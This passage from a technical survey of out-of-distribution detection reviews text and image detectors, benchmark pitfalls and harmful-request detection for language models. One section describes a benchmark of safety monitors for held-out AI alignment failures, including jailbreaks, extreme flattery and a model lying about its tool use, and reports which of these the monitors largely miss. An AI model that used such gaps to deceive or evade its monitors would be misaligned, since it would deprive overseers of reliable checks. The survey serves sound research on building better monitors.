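*On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* (Yang and Liu, 2022) also uses prefix-tuning, but to defend a classifier against attackers who alter words to cause a wrong prediction. It keeps the trained prefix and tunes an additional one at test time, which pulls the model's activations back towards those of correctly classified training examples. The method still assigns every input to a class, so it does not detect OOD inputs. If a classifier for banking requests received a restaurant booking, the additional prefix might even make the booking look more like a banking request.

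Prompt tuning has been applied to OOD detection with CLIP and similar models. It replaces the words around the class name in a class text such as "a photo of a Ragdoll" with trainable vectors and learns them from a few labelled images per class. These vectors usually enter only at the input of the text encoder, whereas a prefix supplies keys and values at every layer. Li and Liang found a similar embedding-only variant too weak for generating text. The OOD score comes from the similarities between the image and the class texts, not from the likelihood of the input.

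With so few images, the learned prompts can easily overfit, and several methods add stand-in outliers to counter this. LoCoOp (2023) takes them from the backgrounds of the ID images. It divides each training image into regions and uses CLIP to classify each one. If the true class is not among the top predictions for a region, LoCoOp treats the region as an outlier and trains the prompts to produce low-confidence predictions for it, much as outlier exposure does with whole images. In a photograph of a Ragdoll on a sofa, these regions would mostly show the sofa. Training on them should keep the prompts from associating sofas with Ragdolls, but it does little to help distinguish a Ragdoll from a Scottish Fold.

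ID-like prompt learning, published in 2024, looks for outliers closer to the ID data. It takes many random crops of the training images and keeps as outliers those that CLIP matches least well to the class. These crops often retain some of the object's colours and textures. The method then learns extra prompts that describe the outliers, so an unfamiliar image can match one of these instead of being assigned to a known class. However, a crop that shows only part of a Ragdoll's ear is still ID and can be wrongly labelled as an outlier, like the ID examples hidden among collected outliers.

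Both methods depend on the contents of a handful of images. Auxiliary prompt tuning, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, adds variety by using both the objects and the backgrounds in images from outside datasets. It can be added to existing prompt-tuning methods, but the builder has to choose and clean a collection of auxiliary outliers, as with ordinary outlier exposure.

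## Detecting unfamiliar or harmful inputs to large language models

The likelihood ratios in the previous section compare a message with an ID set, such as a log of banking requests. A large language model's pretraining data cannot serve as this set, because it is too broad and developers often do not disclose it. For the bank's assistant, the task defines what is ID. A general assistant has no fixed list of tasks, so researchers often define ID as acceptable use and treat harmful requests as OOD.

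The two definitions call for different detectors, because unfamiliar requests can be harmless and harmful ones can be familiar.

| Message to the bank's assistant | Familiar? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| A lost-card report in English | yes | no |
| A lost-card report in Swahili | no | no |
| "How do I get into my ex-husband's account?" | yes | yes |
| A new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training | no | yes |

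If the bank's log is in English and contains many questions about other people's accounts, a detector of unfamiliar inputs will probably reject the Swahili report and accept the question about the ex-husband, which is the opposite of what the bank would want. A classifier's confidence measures how clearly a message fits one of the known classes, which is different from both unfamiliarity and harm. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that detectors built on such classifiers therefore measure the wrong thing, even when the goal is only to find unfamiliar inputs.

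### Unfamiliar topics and the LLaMA models

Liu and colleagues, whose cosine-distance result appeared in the previous section, studied how to detect unfamiliar topics using LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They are not the group that proposed the energy loss. For far-OOD detection, the ID data were film reviews or newsgroup posts, and the OOD data came from other datasets. For near-OOD detection, half of the banking or travel intents in CLINC150 were ID and the other half were OOD.

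They first tested frozen models, then fine-tuned the smallest one with LoRA to write the name of the correct class. The two distance scores use the model's features for the last token of a message. A language model has no separate output for each class, so the two confidence scores use the first token of each class name. The table gives AUROC.

| ID data and model | Mahalanobis | Cosine | Maximum softmax | Energy |
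|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, frozen 7B | 99.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| Film reviews, fine-tuned 7B | 99.3% | 99.3% | 94.7% | 96.1% |
| Banking, frozen 7B | 89.6% | 89.1% | 72.0% | 72.2% |
| Banking, frozen 65B | 95.1% | 95.6% | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| Banking, fine-tuned 7B | 95.8% | 96.4% | 93.6% | 93.0% |
| Travel, frozen 7B | 89.5% | 88.7% | 58.4% | 63.7% |
| Travel, frozen 65B | 95.9% | 97.6% | 73.9% | 75.5% |
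| Travel, fine-tuned 7B | 98.0% | 97.8% | 94.2% | 94.8% |

The distance scores detect far-OOD inputs almost perfectly without any fine-tuning. The confidence scores do poorly on frozen models, which often fail to produce the class names, and fine-tuning largely fixes this. On the near-OOD banking requests, the fine-tuned 7B model does slightly better than the frozen 65B model, so a bank with labelled requests does not need the larger model.

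The models differ more clearly in FPR95. With cosine distance on the banking requests, it was 58.7% for the frozen 7B model, 20.0% for the frozen 65B model and 14.7% for the fine-tuned 7B model. Some of the remaining errors involve requests that are hard to tell apart. For example, the fine-tuned model confused "what is the balance on my bills" with a question about a bank balance.

Liu and colleagues recommend cosine distance, which is barely better than the Mahalanobis score with plenty of ID data but clearly better with very little. With one example per banking intent, cosine distance reached 90.5%, while the Mahalanobis score stayed at 50% because a single example gives no information about the spread of a class. The researchers attribute the success of cosine distance to LLaMA's features pointing in different directions. The average cosine similarity between banking requests was 0.55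 in LLaMA 7B and 0.999 in RoBERTa, where the features of almost all sentences point the same way.

The training method and the number format also affect detection. With film reviews as ID, all the detectors did better when the model learned to write the class name than when it had a separate classifier on top. Storing the frozen 7B model's numbers in 8 bits to save memory lowered the Mahalanobis score's AUROC on film reviews from 99.1% to 95.5%. None of these tests covers harmful requests, and one like the question about the ex-husband's account could pass as an ordinary request about logging in.

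### Ten harmful examples in a 2022 experiment

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tried an OOD detector on harmful requests, using Anthropic models that are now several generations old. Crowdworkers had written one set of prompts asking for ordinary help, such as editing a document, and another trying to provoke harmful answers. The researchers treated the helpful prompts as ID and the harmful ones as OOD.

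The detector takes a vector $v$ of activations from one layer of the language model and compares it with the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the helpful prompts. It subtracts a second distance, which uses only the diagonal of the covariance matrix and so ignores correlations between features. Signed so that higher means more ID, the score is

$$s(x) = (v-\mu)^\top \Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{-1}(v-\mu) - (v-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu).$$

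Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. A prompt that deviates from the mean by (2, 2) follows the correlation, and one that deviates by (2, −2) breaks it. The diagonal distance is 8 for both, but the full distance is 4.4 for the first and 40 for the second, so the scores are 3.6 and −32. The score therefore penalises unusual combinations of features, not merely large ones. It beat the plain Mahalanobis distance for every layer and model size that Bai and colleagues tested. The best AUROC, about 85%, came from the middle layers of their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters.

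They then trained a linear classifier on the frozen activations to separate ten harmful prompts from the helpful ones, repeating the harmful prompts to match the number of helpful ones. AUROC for the 52-billion-parameter model rose to 94%, with a standard deviation of 2 points over five random choices of examples.

Bai and colleagues considered this gain large because a model with 13 million parameters reached 86% after seeing ten harmful examples. That is about the same as the best result without any examples from the 52-billion-parameter model, which is 4,000 times larger. However, the comparison also changes the detector, from a distance score to a trained classifier.

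They call the procedure few-shot outlier exposure, but the ten prompts are targeted OOD data because they came from the same collection as the harmful test prompts. Ten examples of one kind of harm might help much less against another. The detector without examples has a lower AUROC, but it does not depend on any particular kind of harmful content.

### Learning what acceptable prompts look like

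Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, also model only acceptable prompts and treat anything atypical as a possible threat. Their method, T3, uses about 40,000 prompts from public instruction datasets. The main text lists three sources, but the appendix adds a fourth, Anthropic's HH-RLHF. This matters because Ganguly and colleagues report that even the preferred responses in HH-RLHF contain a lot of toxic text.

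Three embedding models, which place texts with similar meanings close together, convert each prompt into vectors. T3 then draws a ball around each safe reference prompt, just large enough to reach its $k$th-nearest neighbour among the reference prompts. It also draws a ball around each new prompt, which reaches the $k$th-nearest neighbour among the other new prompts. Each embedding model supplies four features:

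| Feature | Meaning for a new prompt |
|---|---|
| Precision | Whether it lies inside any reference prompt's ball |
| Density | How many reference balls contain it, rescaled |
| Recall | The share of reference prompts inside its own ball |
| Coverage | Whether its own ball contains any reference prompt |

Here, precision and recall describe single prompts and differ from the measures in the first section. T3 fits a density model or a one-class boundary to the twelve resulting numbers for safe prompts, and flags new prompts whose numbers do not match those of safe prompts.

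The next table compares the version with a one-class boundary against the best competitor on each test set. False alarms are the share of safe prompts flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful ones (FAR95 in the first section).

| Harmful test set | T3, AUROC | T3, false alarms | Lowest false alarms of any competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 99.4% | 2.0% | 51.7% |
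| Davidson (hateful tweets) | 99.1% | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 96.8% | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 95.8% | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| HarmBench (harmful instructions) | 81.0% | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 60.8% | 87.6% | 72.7% |
| XSTest (harmful prompts worded like safe ones) | 58.0% | 87.6% | 73.8% |

T3 does very well on some sets, but its claimed advantage is overstated. Ganguly and colleagues compare T3's 3.5% on Davidson with 61.7% for the "best baseline", although their own results include 10.7% for Perspective API, a commercial moderation service. On the last three sets, T3 flags most safe prompts, and at least one competitor has fewer false alarms.

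The detectors may also do well more because the harmful examples are unfamiliar than because they are harmful. The harmful examples come from each benchmark, while the safe ones come from the collections of instructions. Even a harmless tweet does not look like an instruction, so a detector could separate the two without recognising anything offensive. Scoring harmless tweets from the same benchmarks would test this. T3 does worst on BeaverTails and XSTest, where harmful requests look more like ordinary ones. When Ganguly and colleagues used preferred responses from HH-RLHF as ID and rejected responses as OOD, no method did much better than chance. However, T3 reached an AUROC of 98%, with 4.4% false alarms, on harmful requests disguised as study questions, which is evidence against the unfamiliarity explanation.

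Another problem is that recall and coverage depend on which other prompts are in the batch. Suppose $k=5$ and a batch contains 200 nearly identical scam requests. The ball around each request is tiny and contains no safe reference prompts, so coverage is zero. If one such request arrives among 199 ordinary ones, its ball must be large enough to reach five of them, so it probably also includes some safe reference prompts, which makes the request look more typical. Removing these two features raised false alarms on four test sets from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. A bank that receives harmful requests one at a time should therefore test T3 on realistic batches.

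Ganguly and colleagues also used OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that safety systems often refuse by mistake. While catching 95% of toxic prompts, T3 with a density model flagged 22.2% of these harmless ones, compared with 14.8% for a version of the safety classifier Llama Guard and 43.5% for another classifier, DuoGuard. For this test, the researchers trained T3 on 3,500 safe prompts from OR-Bench. The result suggests that T3 can learn from examples to accept unusual harmless prompts, but it doesn't show that T3 would accept them without such examples.

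### Adding OOD detectors to a safety classifier

A builder can also keep a safety classifier and add an OOD detector for the failures it misses. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark, MOOD, to test this. It covers whole conversations, so the harm may be in the model's answer rather than the user's request. Existing safety classifiers have been trained on so much data that almost no known failure is certain to be new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on a restricted dataset and held back seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lies about using software tools.

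They tried four kinds of OOD detector. One was an ensemble of five safety classifiers, scored by the highest probability of harm from any member. Two others used the perplexity of a model fine-tuned on safe conversations and the Mahalanobis distance of the classifier's internal features. The fourth prompted a language model to rate how certain it was that a conversation was acceptable. They did not test outlier exposure, pseudo-labels or prefix tuning.

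Feng and colleagues combined the classifier with a detector by adding their scores, giving the detector the largest weight that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of harm. Choosing the weight this way requires no examples of the held-back failures. Every threshold flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives average recall over the seven kinds of failure for a model with 9 billion parameters, and the share of safe conversations flagged after machine translation into Swahili.

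| Monitor | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Ensemble of five classifiers | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| Classifier and rated certainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| Classifier and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Classifier and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Classifier, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | 45.7% | 97.8% |
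| Classifier and Mahalanobis distance, with 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The ensemble did slightly worse than a single classifier because its members gave highly correlated outputs. This fits the earlier concern that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights may be too alike to form a useful ensemble. Taking the highest score instead of the average may also have contributed to the worse result.

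Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance together raised recall on jailbreaks from 46.3% to 70.0%. On insecure code and on lies about tools, every monitor caught less than 15%. Feng and colleagues explain that perplexity averages over the whole conversation, so a few odd tokens in a long exchange hardly change it.

The gain in recall comes with false alarms that the 1% threshold does not reflect. If 1,000 harmless conversations include 20 in Swahili, the monitor with Mahalanobis distance flags about 10 of the other 980 and nearly all of the 20, so about two thirds of its false alarms affect Swahili speakers. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's ID data removed most of these false alarms without lowering recall, but somebody first had to notice the problem and confirm that the conversations were harmless.

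### Which outliers each goal requires

If the bank wants to catch unfamiliar requests, it can use harmless outliers such as restaurant bookings, poems and programming questions, and nobody has to judge whether they are dangerous. The Swahili lost-card report belongs in the ID data, along with other unusual but harmless messages that the assistant should answer.

Most of those outliers would not help the detector catch harmful requests, since learning to reject poems does not teach it to reject the question about the ex-husband's account. The bank needs outliers that are harmful requests in ordinary banking language. It also needs harmless requests with similar wording as in-distribution (ID) examples, such as "How do I get back into my own account after my divorce?" Otherwise the detector may learn to reject every mention of a former spouse. The bank must also remove harmful requests from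 its ID log, because training on them as ID teaches the detector to accept them.

Unlabelled traffic is a better source of unfamiliar examples than of harmful ones. A filter such as SAL selects messages that affect the classifier differently from the ID data, so it might well pick out the Swahili report and miss the ex-husband example. People have to label harmful examples, or a language model can write them, as the earlier section on generated outliers describes.

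Collecting examples of more kinds of harm helps only partly. Feng and colleagues trained classifiers on six of their seven kinds of failure and tested them on the seventh. They compared each classifier with the combined detections of six separate classifiers, each trained on one of the six kinds. Training on all six together did much better on a few held-out kinds, such as hidden use of tools, but made little difference on most. A bank with a broad collection of harmful examples therefore still has reason to run a detector for unfamiliar requests alongside its safety classifier, and to send the requests that detector flags to an employee instead of refusing them.

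## Checking whether a reported gain is real

Papers on OOD detection often report gains of one or two points of AUROC, and choices in the experiment can move a result by more than that. A builder who reads such a paper can ask five questions:

1. Did the researchers use OOD data to choose settings?
2. Do the training outliers share classes or a source with the OOD test set?
3. Does the OOD test set contain ID inputs, or some giveaway unrelated to their content?
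4. Do the methods use the same network and similar amounts of computation, and do they classify ID inputs equally well?
5. Does the gain hold on near-OOD data, on other datasets and with other random seeds?

The order matters, because repeating an experiment with more seeds does not help if its test set is wrong.

### OOD data in validation

Most detectors have settings, such as a temperature or the size of a change to the pixels. If researchers pick the setting with the highest AUROC on OOD examples, someone without such examples cannot expect the same result. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) measured how much this matters by comparing four detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD image sets, first with fixed settings and then with settings tuned on OOD examples. The paper's own detector, POD, uses the average squared distance to examples of the closest ID class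 and has nothing to tune. With a tenth of the ID training data, POD beat the Mahalanobis score with fixed settings on 10 of the 16 pairs, but lost to the tuned Mahalanobis score on 10 of the 16.

Tuning can also favour the older methods. In *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) trained POE, which masks words in ID messages, without any real OOD data. For three competitors, including ODIN, they reported results at the settings that worked best on the test pairs. POE's lead over those three is therefore probably an underestimate. The energy and Mahalanobis scores are a fairer comparison because they had no settings to tune.

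*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 detectors for images, sets aside separate OOD images for validation. For the CIFAR sets, these are 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that don't appear in the test. Other Tiny ImageNet classes do appear there, so validation and test still share a source. PTO had a stronger form of this problem because it was validated on Yelp reviews and then tested on Yelp. If a builder has only ID data, the most relevant results come from settings that researchers fixed in advance or chose by ID accuracy, as Lang and colleagues did for ASoul.

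### Outliers that resemble the test set

In the benchmark's first edition, *OpenOOD* (2022), some training outliers belonged to the same classes as the OOD test images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. For the new edition, they took the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 related to CIFAR classes. The remaining 597 classes, called TIN-597, serve as outliers for both CIFAR datasets. They did not test outlier exposure with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data, partly because they could hardly find outliers that did not overlap with the test data.

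Outliers can still resemble a test set after shared classes are removed. With CIFAR-100 as ID, outlier exposure raised average near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet from 80.3% to 88.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the good result to the similarity between Tiny ImageNet and the outliers. The average gain of 8 points could even be 16 points on Tiny ImageNet and none on CIFAR-10. That would fit the original 2018 experiment, where outlier exposure added only 0.3 points for this pair of CIFAR sets. A builder should therefore check the result on each test set and give most weight to sets from a different source than the outliers.

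### ID inputs in the OOD test set

A detector loses points for correctly accepting a familiar image if that image is mislabelled as OOD in the benchmark. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of several OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, and left unclear images out of the count.

| OOD test set | Share of images containing an ImageNet-1K class |
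|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from overlapping labels. For example, the Places set includes hayfields, and "hay" is an ImageNet class. Comparing lists of class names can catch these errors, but it can't catch errors in individual pictures, such as a photograph labelled "sky" that also shows a plane.

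The effect on FPR95 is easy to calculate. Let $c$ be the share of supposed OOD images that are really ID, and $a$ the share of these that the detector accepts. Then

$$\text{measured FPR95} = c\,a + (1-c)\,\text{true FPR95}.$$

At $c = 0.57$, as in Species, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of ID images would have a measured FPR95 of 54%. The ranking of two detectors can also reverse. Suppose a weak detector accepts 60% of the hidden ID images and 20% of the real OOD images, and a strong one accepts 95% and 10%. The measured FPR95 is 43% for the weak detector and 58% for the strong one.

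Bitterwolf and colleagues found that removing ID images from the test sets also changed the gap between real detectors. On Species, it lowered a Vision Transformer's FPR95 by 25.6 points with maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the images counted as false positives on this set contained ID objects.

This also affects *OpenOOD v1.5*, whose near-OOD group for ImageNet-1K consists of SSB-hard and a cleaner set, NINCO. If hidden ID images score like other ID images, a perfect detector has an AUROC of 50% on them, so its overall AUROC is $1 - c/2$. That is 79.2% on SSB-hard, and at most 89.6% on average for the group. The best near-OOD result in the benchmark is 82.2%, so the remaining room for improvement may be smaller than it looks. The calculation is probably too pessimistic, since hidden objects are often small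 or partly covered, and the best detector on the far-OOD group reached 96.1%, above the calculated limit of 94.5%.

NINCO contains 5,879 images in 64 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected every image themselves, with a network's five most likely ID classes displayed as a reminder, and dropped any doubtful case. They concluded that automatic filtering cannot produce a test set that is both clean and difficult, because the filter would need to solve the same problem as the detectors being tested. On NINCO, many detectors did not consistently outperform maximum softmax probability.

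Text benchmarks can have the same fault. One of the tests by Kim and colleagues uses IMDB film reviews as ID and edited versions of such reviews as OOD. The edits turn positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive, so the edited reviews still belong to the classifier's two classes. None of the detectors exceeded an AUROC of 62.5%, but these low scores should not worry someone who wants a working sentiment classifier.

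A test set can also be too easy for reasons unrelated to unfamiliar content. Zhang and colleagues excluded the widely used resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet because the resizing left obvious artefacts. Some of the most striking results for leave-out classifiers and WOODS came from these sets and may partly reflect the artefacts. Zhang and colleagues also object to ImageNet-O because its creators chose images on which a particular network is confidently wrong. ImageNet-O was the only set where disagreement among ensemble members gave the best score, so that result is weak evidence about ordinary OOD images.

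### The same network, computation and ID accuracy

Some scores depend so much on the network that comparing them across networks is meaningless. RankFeat gave the best result in the earlier comparison of ensembles on ImageNet, where three DenseNets reached an FPR95 of 41.2%. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, its far-OOD AUROC with a ResNet-50 was 53.9%, hardly better than chance. The two best scores for the ResNet-50, ASH and ReAct, also became much worse on image transformers, while a relative version of the Mahalanobis score did better on them. The transformers classified ImageNet more accurately (about 81% against 76%) but showed no clear advantage in detection.

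A paper should report in-distribution (ID) accuracy next to the detection result, because a method can improve one while lowering the other. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, outlier exposure lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 95.1% to 94.6%. UDG, which uses clustering to find outliers in a mixed pool of images, lowered accuracy on a 200-class version of ImageNet from 86.4% to 68.1%. That loss would be hard to accept even for better detection, and UDG's detection was also worse.

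Comparisons of simple scores should also account for computation. Zhang and colleagues timed the detectors on batches of 200 images. Maximum softmax probability and the maximum logit added almost nothing to the classifier's running time, but nearest-neighbour search and some other methods could increase it by orders of magnitude. A fair comparison for an ensemble should include a larger single network, which can match the ensemble in some cases.

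### Near-OOD data, other datasets and seeds

The next table gives AUROC from *OpenOOD v1.5*, mostly averaged over three training runs of a ResNet-18. The benchmark's main results include no deep ensemble. The nearest substitutes are MDSEns, which combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers, and MCD, which trains several output layers on one network to give different predictions on outliers.

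| Method | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | ImageNet-200, near-OOD | ImageNet-200, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 80.9% | 79.8% | 82.5% | 90.9% |
| MDSEns | 60.4% | 46.3% | 66.0% | 54.3% | 69.3% |
| MCD, with outliers | 91.0% | 77.1% | 74.7% | 83.6% | 88.9% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 88.3% | 81.4% | 84.8% | 89.0% |

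Outlier exposure has the highest near-OOD result for all three ID sets. Its advantage is large on the CIFAR sets but only 1.5 points on ImageNet-200, where it also lowers far-OOD AUROC by 1.1 points. On far-OOD images for CIFAR-100, two scores that use an ordinary classifier and no outliers did slightly better than outlier exposure (82.9% and 82.4%). So the benefit depends on how well the outliers match the test set, even in a benchmark that keeps their classes separate.

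Near-OOD test sets vary in how they are defined and how hard they are. The first edition of *OpenOOD* defines near-OOD sets as having only a semantic shift, while far-OOD sets also differ plainly in style. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues instead grouped the sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. Mukhoti and colleagues found that every baseline, including a deep ensemble of five networks, had a much lower AUROC on their generated near-OOD images than on the usual test sets.

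A gain on a few pairs of datasets may disappear on others. Tajwar and colleagues compared detectors on 16 pairs, using the same kind of network and fixed settings, and found that no detector beat another on all 16. The Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on 12 pairs with the full ID training set but on only 3 with a tenth of the data, which they attribute to the difficulty of estimating a covariance matrix from few examples. Similarly, ASH beats maximum softmax probability on far-OOD images by 10.5 points for ImageNet-1K but loses to it by 12.2 points for CIFAR-10.

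Tajwar and colleagues use two small artificial datasets of points on a plane to explain why such reversals are hard to avoid. The ID classifier makes no errors on either dataset. In the first, the OOD points lie far from both the ID points and the boundary between the classes. The classifier is more confident about them than about the ID points, so maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 0%, while distance to the nearest training example has an AUROC of 100%. In the second, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, next to a few stray ID points. Maximum softmax probability then has an AUROC of 100%, and distance to the nearest training example has an AUROC of 32.5%.

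Variation between seeds matters most when differences are small. On CIFAR-10, maximum softmax probability beats the energy score by 0.45 points on near-OOD images, but the standard deviations over three runs are 0.25 and 0.46 points. The 6.8-point gain from outlier exposure is much larger than this variation. On far-OOD images for CIFAR-100, outlier exposure's 1.6-point lead over the energy score is less convincing because its standard deviation is 1.5 points.

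The size of the test set adds further uncertainty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) recalculates AUROC with a conservative correction for finite sample size. On CIFAR-100 with near-OOD images, the correction lowers maximum softmax probability from 80.4% to 79.2%, and the same score with a tuned temperature from 81.0% to 79.8%, so their order does not change. This suggests that an absolute AUROC may not be accurate to the last percentage point, but it does not show that a small difference between two methods is noise.

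A final variation adds unusually styled images of ID classes to the ID test set. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted photographs, newly collected pictures, and drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Near-OOD AUROC for maximum softmax probability on ImageNet-1K fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other detectors also lost more than 10 points. The bank could similarly add lost-card reports written in slang to its ID test messages. If the gain disappears, the detector was probably reacting to style.

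### What the CLINC150 results can tell a builder

CLINC150 is the dataset closest to the bank's problem. The table lists the results of studies that used it to test several techniques from the preceding sections.

| Method | Intents treated as ID | Backbone | OOD data used | AUROC | FPR95 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, Mahalanobis distance | All 150 (15,000 messages) | RoBERTa | None | 97.6% | 12.7% | Kim and colleagues |
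| POE, Mahalanobis distance | All 150 (15,000 messages) | RoBERTa | None | 97.7% | 12.3% | Kim and colleagues |
| POE, Mahalanobis distance | All 150 (7,500 messages) | RoBERTa | None | 97.5% | 12.1% | Kim and colleagues |
| Ordinary classifier, energy score | All 150 (15,000 messages) | BERT | 100 messages for validation | 97.6% | 10.2% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Energy loss | All 150 (15,000 messages) | BERT | 250 for training, 100 for validation | 98.1% | 8.2% | Ouyang and colleagues |
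| PTO | All 150 (15,000 messages, labels unused) | GPT-2 | 100 for validation | 92.8% | 27.8% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| PTO with labels and OOD examples | All 150 (15,000 messages) | GPT-2 | 250 for training, 100 for validation | 96.7% | 17.6% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Prefix-tuned classifier, energy score | All 150 | GPT-2 | None in training | 97.0% | – | Cho and colleagues (2023) |
| Likelihood ratio with LoRA | All 150 | Llama 2, 7B | None in training | 91.7% | 38.4% | Zhang, Xiao and colleagues |
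| LaCL (layers combined) | Half | BERT | None in training | – | 26.6% | Cho and colleagues (2022) |

The rows can't fairly be ranked from best to worst because they differ in their backbones, labels and OOD data. LaCL's OOD messages come from the other half of the intents, so they resemble the ID messages more than the official OOD messages in the other rows do. Even the number of official OOD messages varies, since Kim and colleagues list 1,200 and PTO's test has 1,000. ASoul's best-known CLINC150 figure, 95.4%, doesn't fit in the table because it is an F1 for decisions at one threshold, with a quarter of the intents as ID. The table includes neither a deep ensemble nor a method that learns from wild data, so it can't be used to judge them.

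A baseline that appears in two papers gives a rough idea of how much these differences matter. Ouyang and colleagues report an AUROC of 97.6% for a BERT classifier with the energy score, and Kim and colleagues report 97.0%. This 0.6-point gap is larger than the gap between several different methods in the table.

Comparisons within one study are safer but still need checking. With all 15,000 training messages, POE accepts 0.33 percentage points fewer OOD messages than the ordinary classifier, or 4 of the 1,200. With half the training data, the difference grows to 5.5 points, or 66 messages. However, POE both adds masked sentences and trains with a contrastive loss that groups messages by class. Training with the same kind of loss but no masked sentences gave an FPR95 of 11.2% on the full dataset, better than POE's 12.3%, and 13.9% on the smaller one, slightly worse than POE's 12.1%. Most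 of the gain on the smaller dataset therefore comes from the loss, as it did for LaCL.

The published ablation overstates the gain from pseudo-outliers because it mixes two scores. It compares training losses on the smaller dataset and lists the Mahalanobis distance as the score for every row. But the 95.18% for ordinary training is the result for maximum softmax probability in the main comparison, where the Mahalanobis distance reaches 96.81%. Adding an outlier-exposure penalty on the masked sentences gives 96.90%, so the gain is about 0.1 points when both rows use the Mahalanobis distance, rather than the apparent 1.7.

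POE's clearest success is on a background shift, but a builder may not want to reject inputs of this kind. With short film reviews as ID and Yelp reviews as OOD, FPR95 fell from 60.2% with the contrastive loss alone to 36.8% with POE.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

A gain can survive all five checks and still leave a more basic doubt. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, an extended version of the position paper by Li, Lu and colleagues mentioned in the previous section, argues that a classifier trained on ID data is the wrong tool for the task. The argument runs as follows:

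1. OOD detection asks whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data.
2. A classifier trained only on ID classes learns what separates those classes from one another. It has no reason to learn what separates them from everything else.
3. A score based on features therefore asks whether an input has unusual features, and an OOD input may not.
4. A score based on confidence asks whether the classifier is unsure which ID label applies. Some ID inputs are ambiguous, and some OOD inputs get a confident label.
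5. These errors come from the question the classifier learned to answer, so a better score, a larger network or more ID data cannot fully remove them.

To support the claim about features, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of ID images correctly, but its features for dogs almost coincided with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. They also trained a linear classifier on ID and OOD features from networks trained on ImageNet, to estimate how well the best possible detector could perform. This classifier still made errors on difficult OOD sets, and they call these errors irreducible.

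Useful features can also be hard to separate from the rest. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that worked best for a given OOD set, the Mahalanobis score improved by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped most with one OOD set made detection worse on others, so the builder would have to know the OOD inputs in advance to choose them.

Classifiers were unsure about ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes, and several confidence scores separated these images from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had an FPR95 of at least 95% on one new dataset and 83% to 88% on a second.

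The premises about ordinary classifiers are convincing, but some of this evidence is weaker than it appears. A linear classifier's error is not a true lower limit, because a detector with a curved boundary might separate features that a linear one can't. The language dataset with the highest FPR95 has the same three labels as the training data and differs mainly in where its sentences come from. Accepting those sentences may be correct, as it was for the film-review classifier to accept Yelp reviews.

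The image evidence also has a contamination problem. One of the main examples of confident errors is the "striped" class of the Textures set, but Bitterwolf and colleagues note that its pictures often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class. Some of the confident predictions that Li and colleagues count as failures may therefore be correct.

Larger networks reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. On ImageNet-OOD, a set chosen to avoid overlap with ImageNet-1K, maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 of 83.2% with a ResNet-18 and 56.2% with a very large transformer pretrained on internet images. Even for the larger network, Li and colleagues estimate an irreducible error of more than 5%.

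### How far the argument reaches each technique

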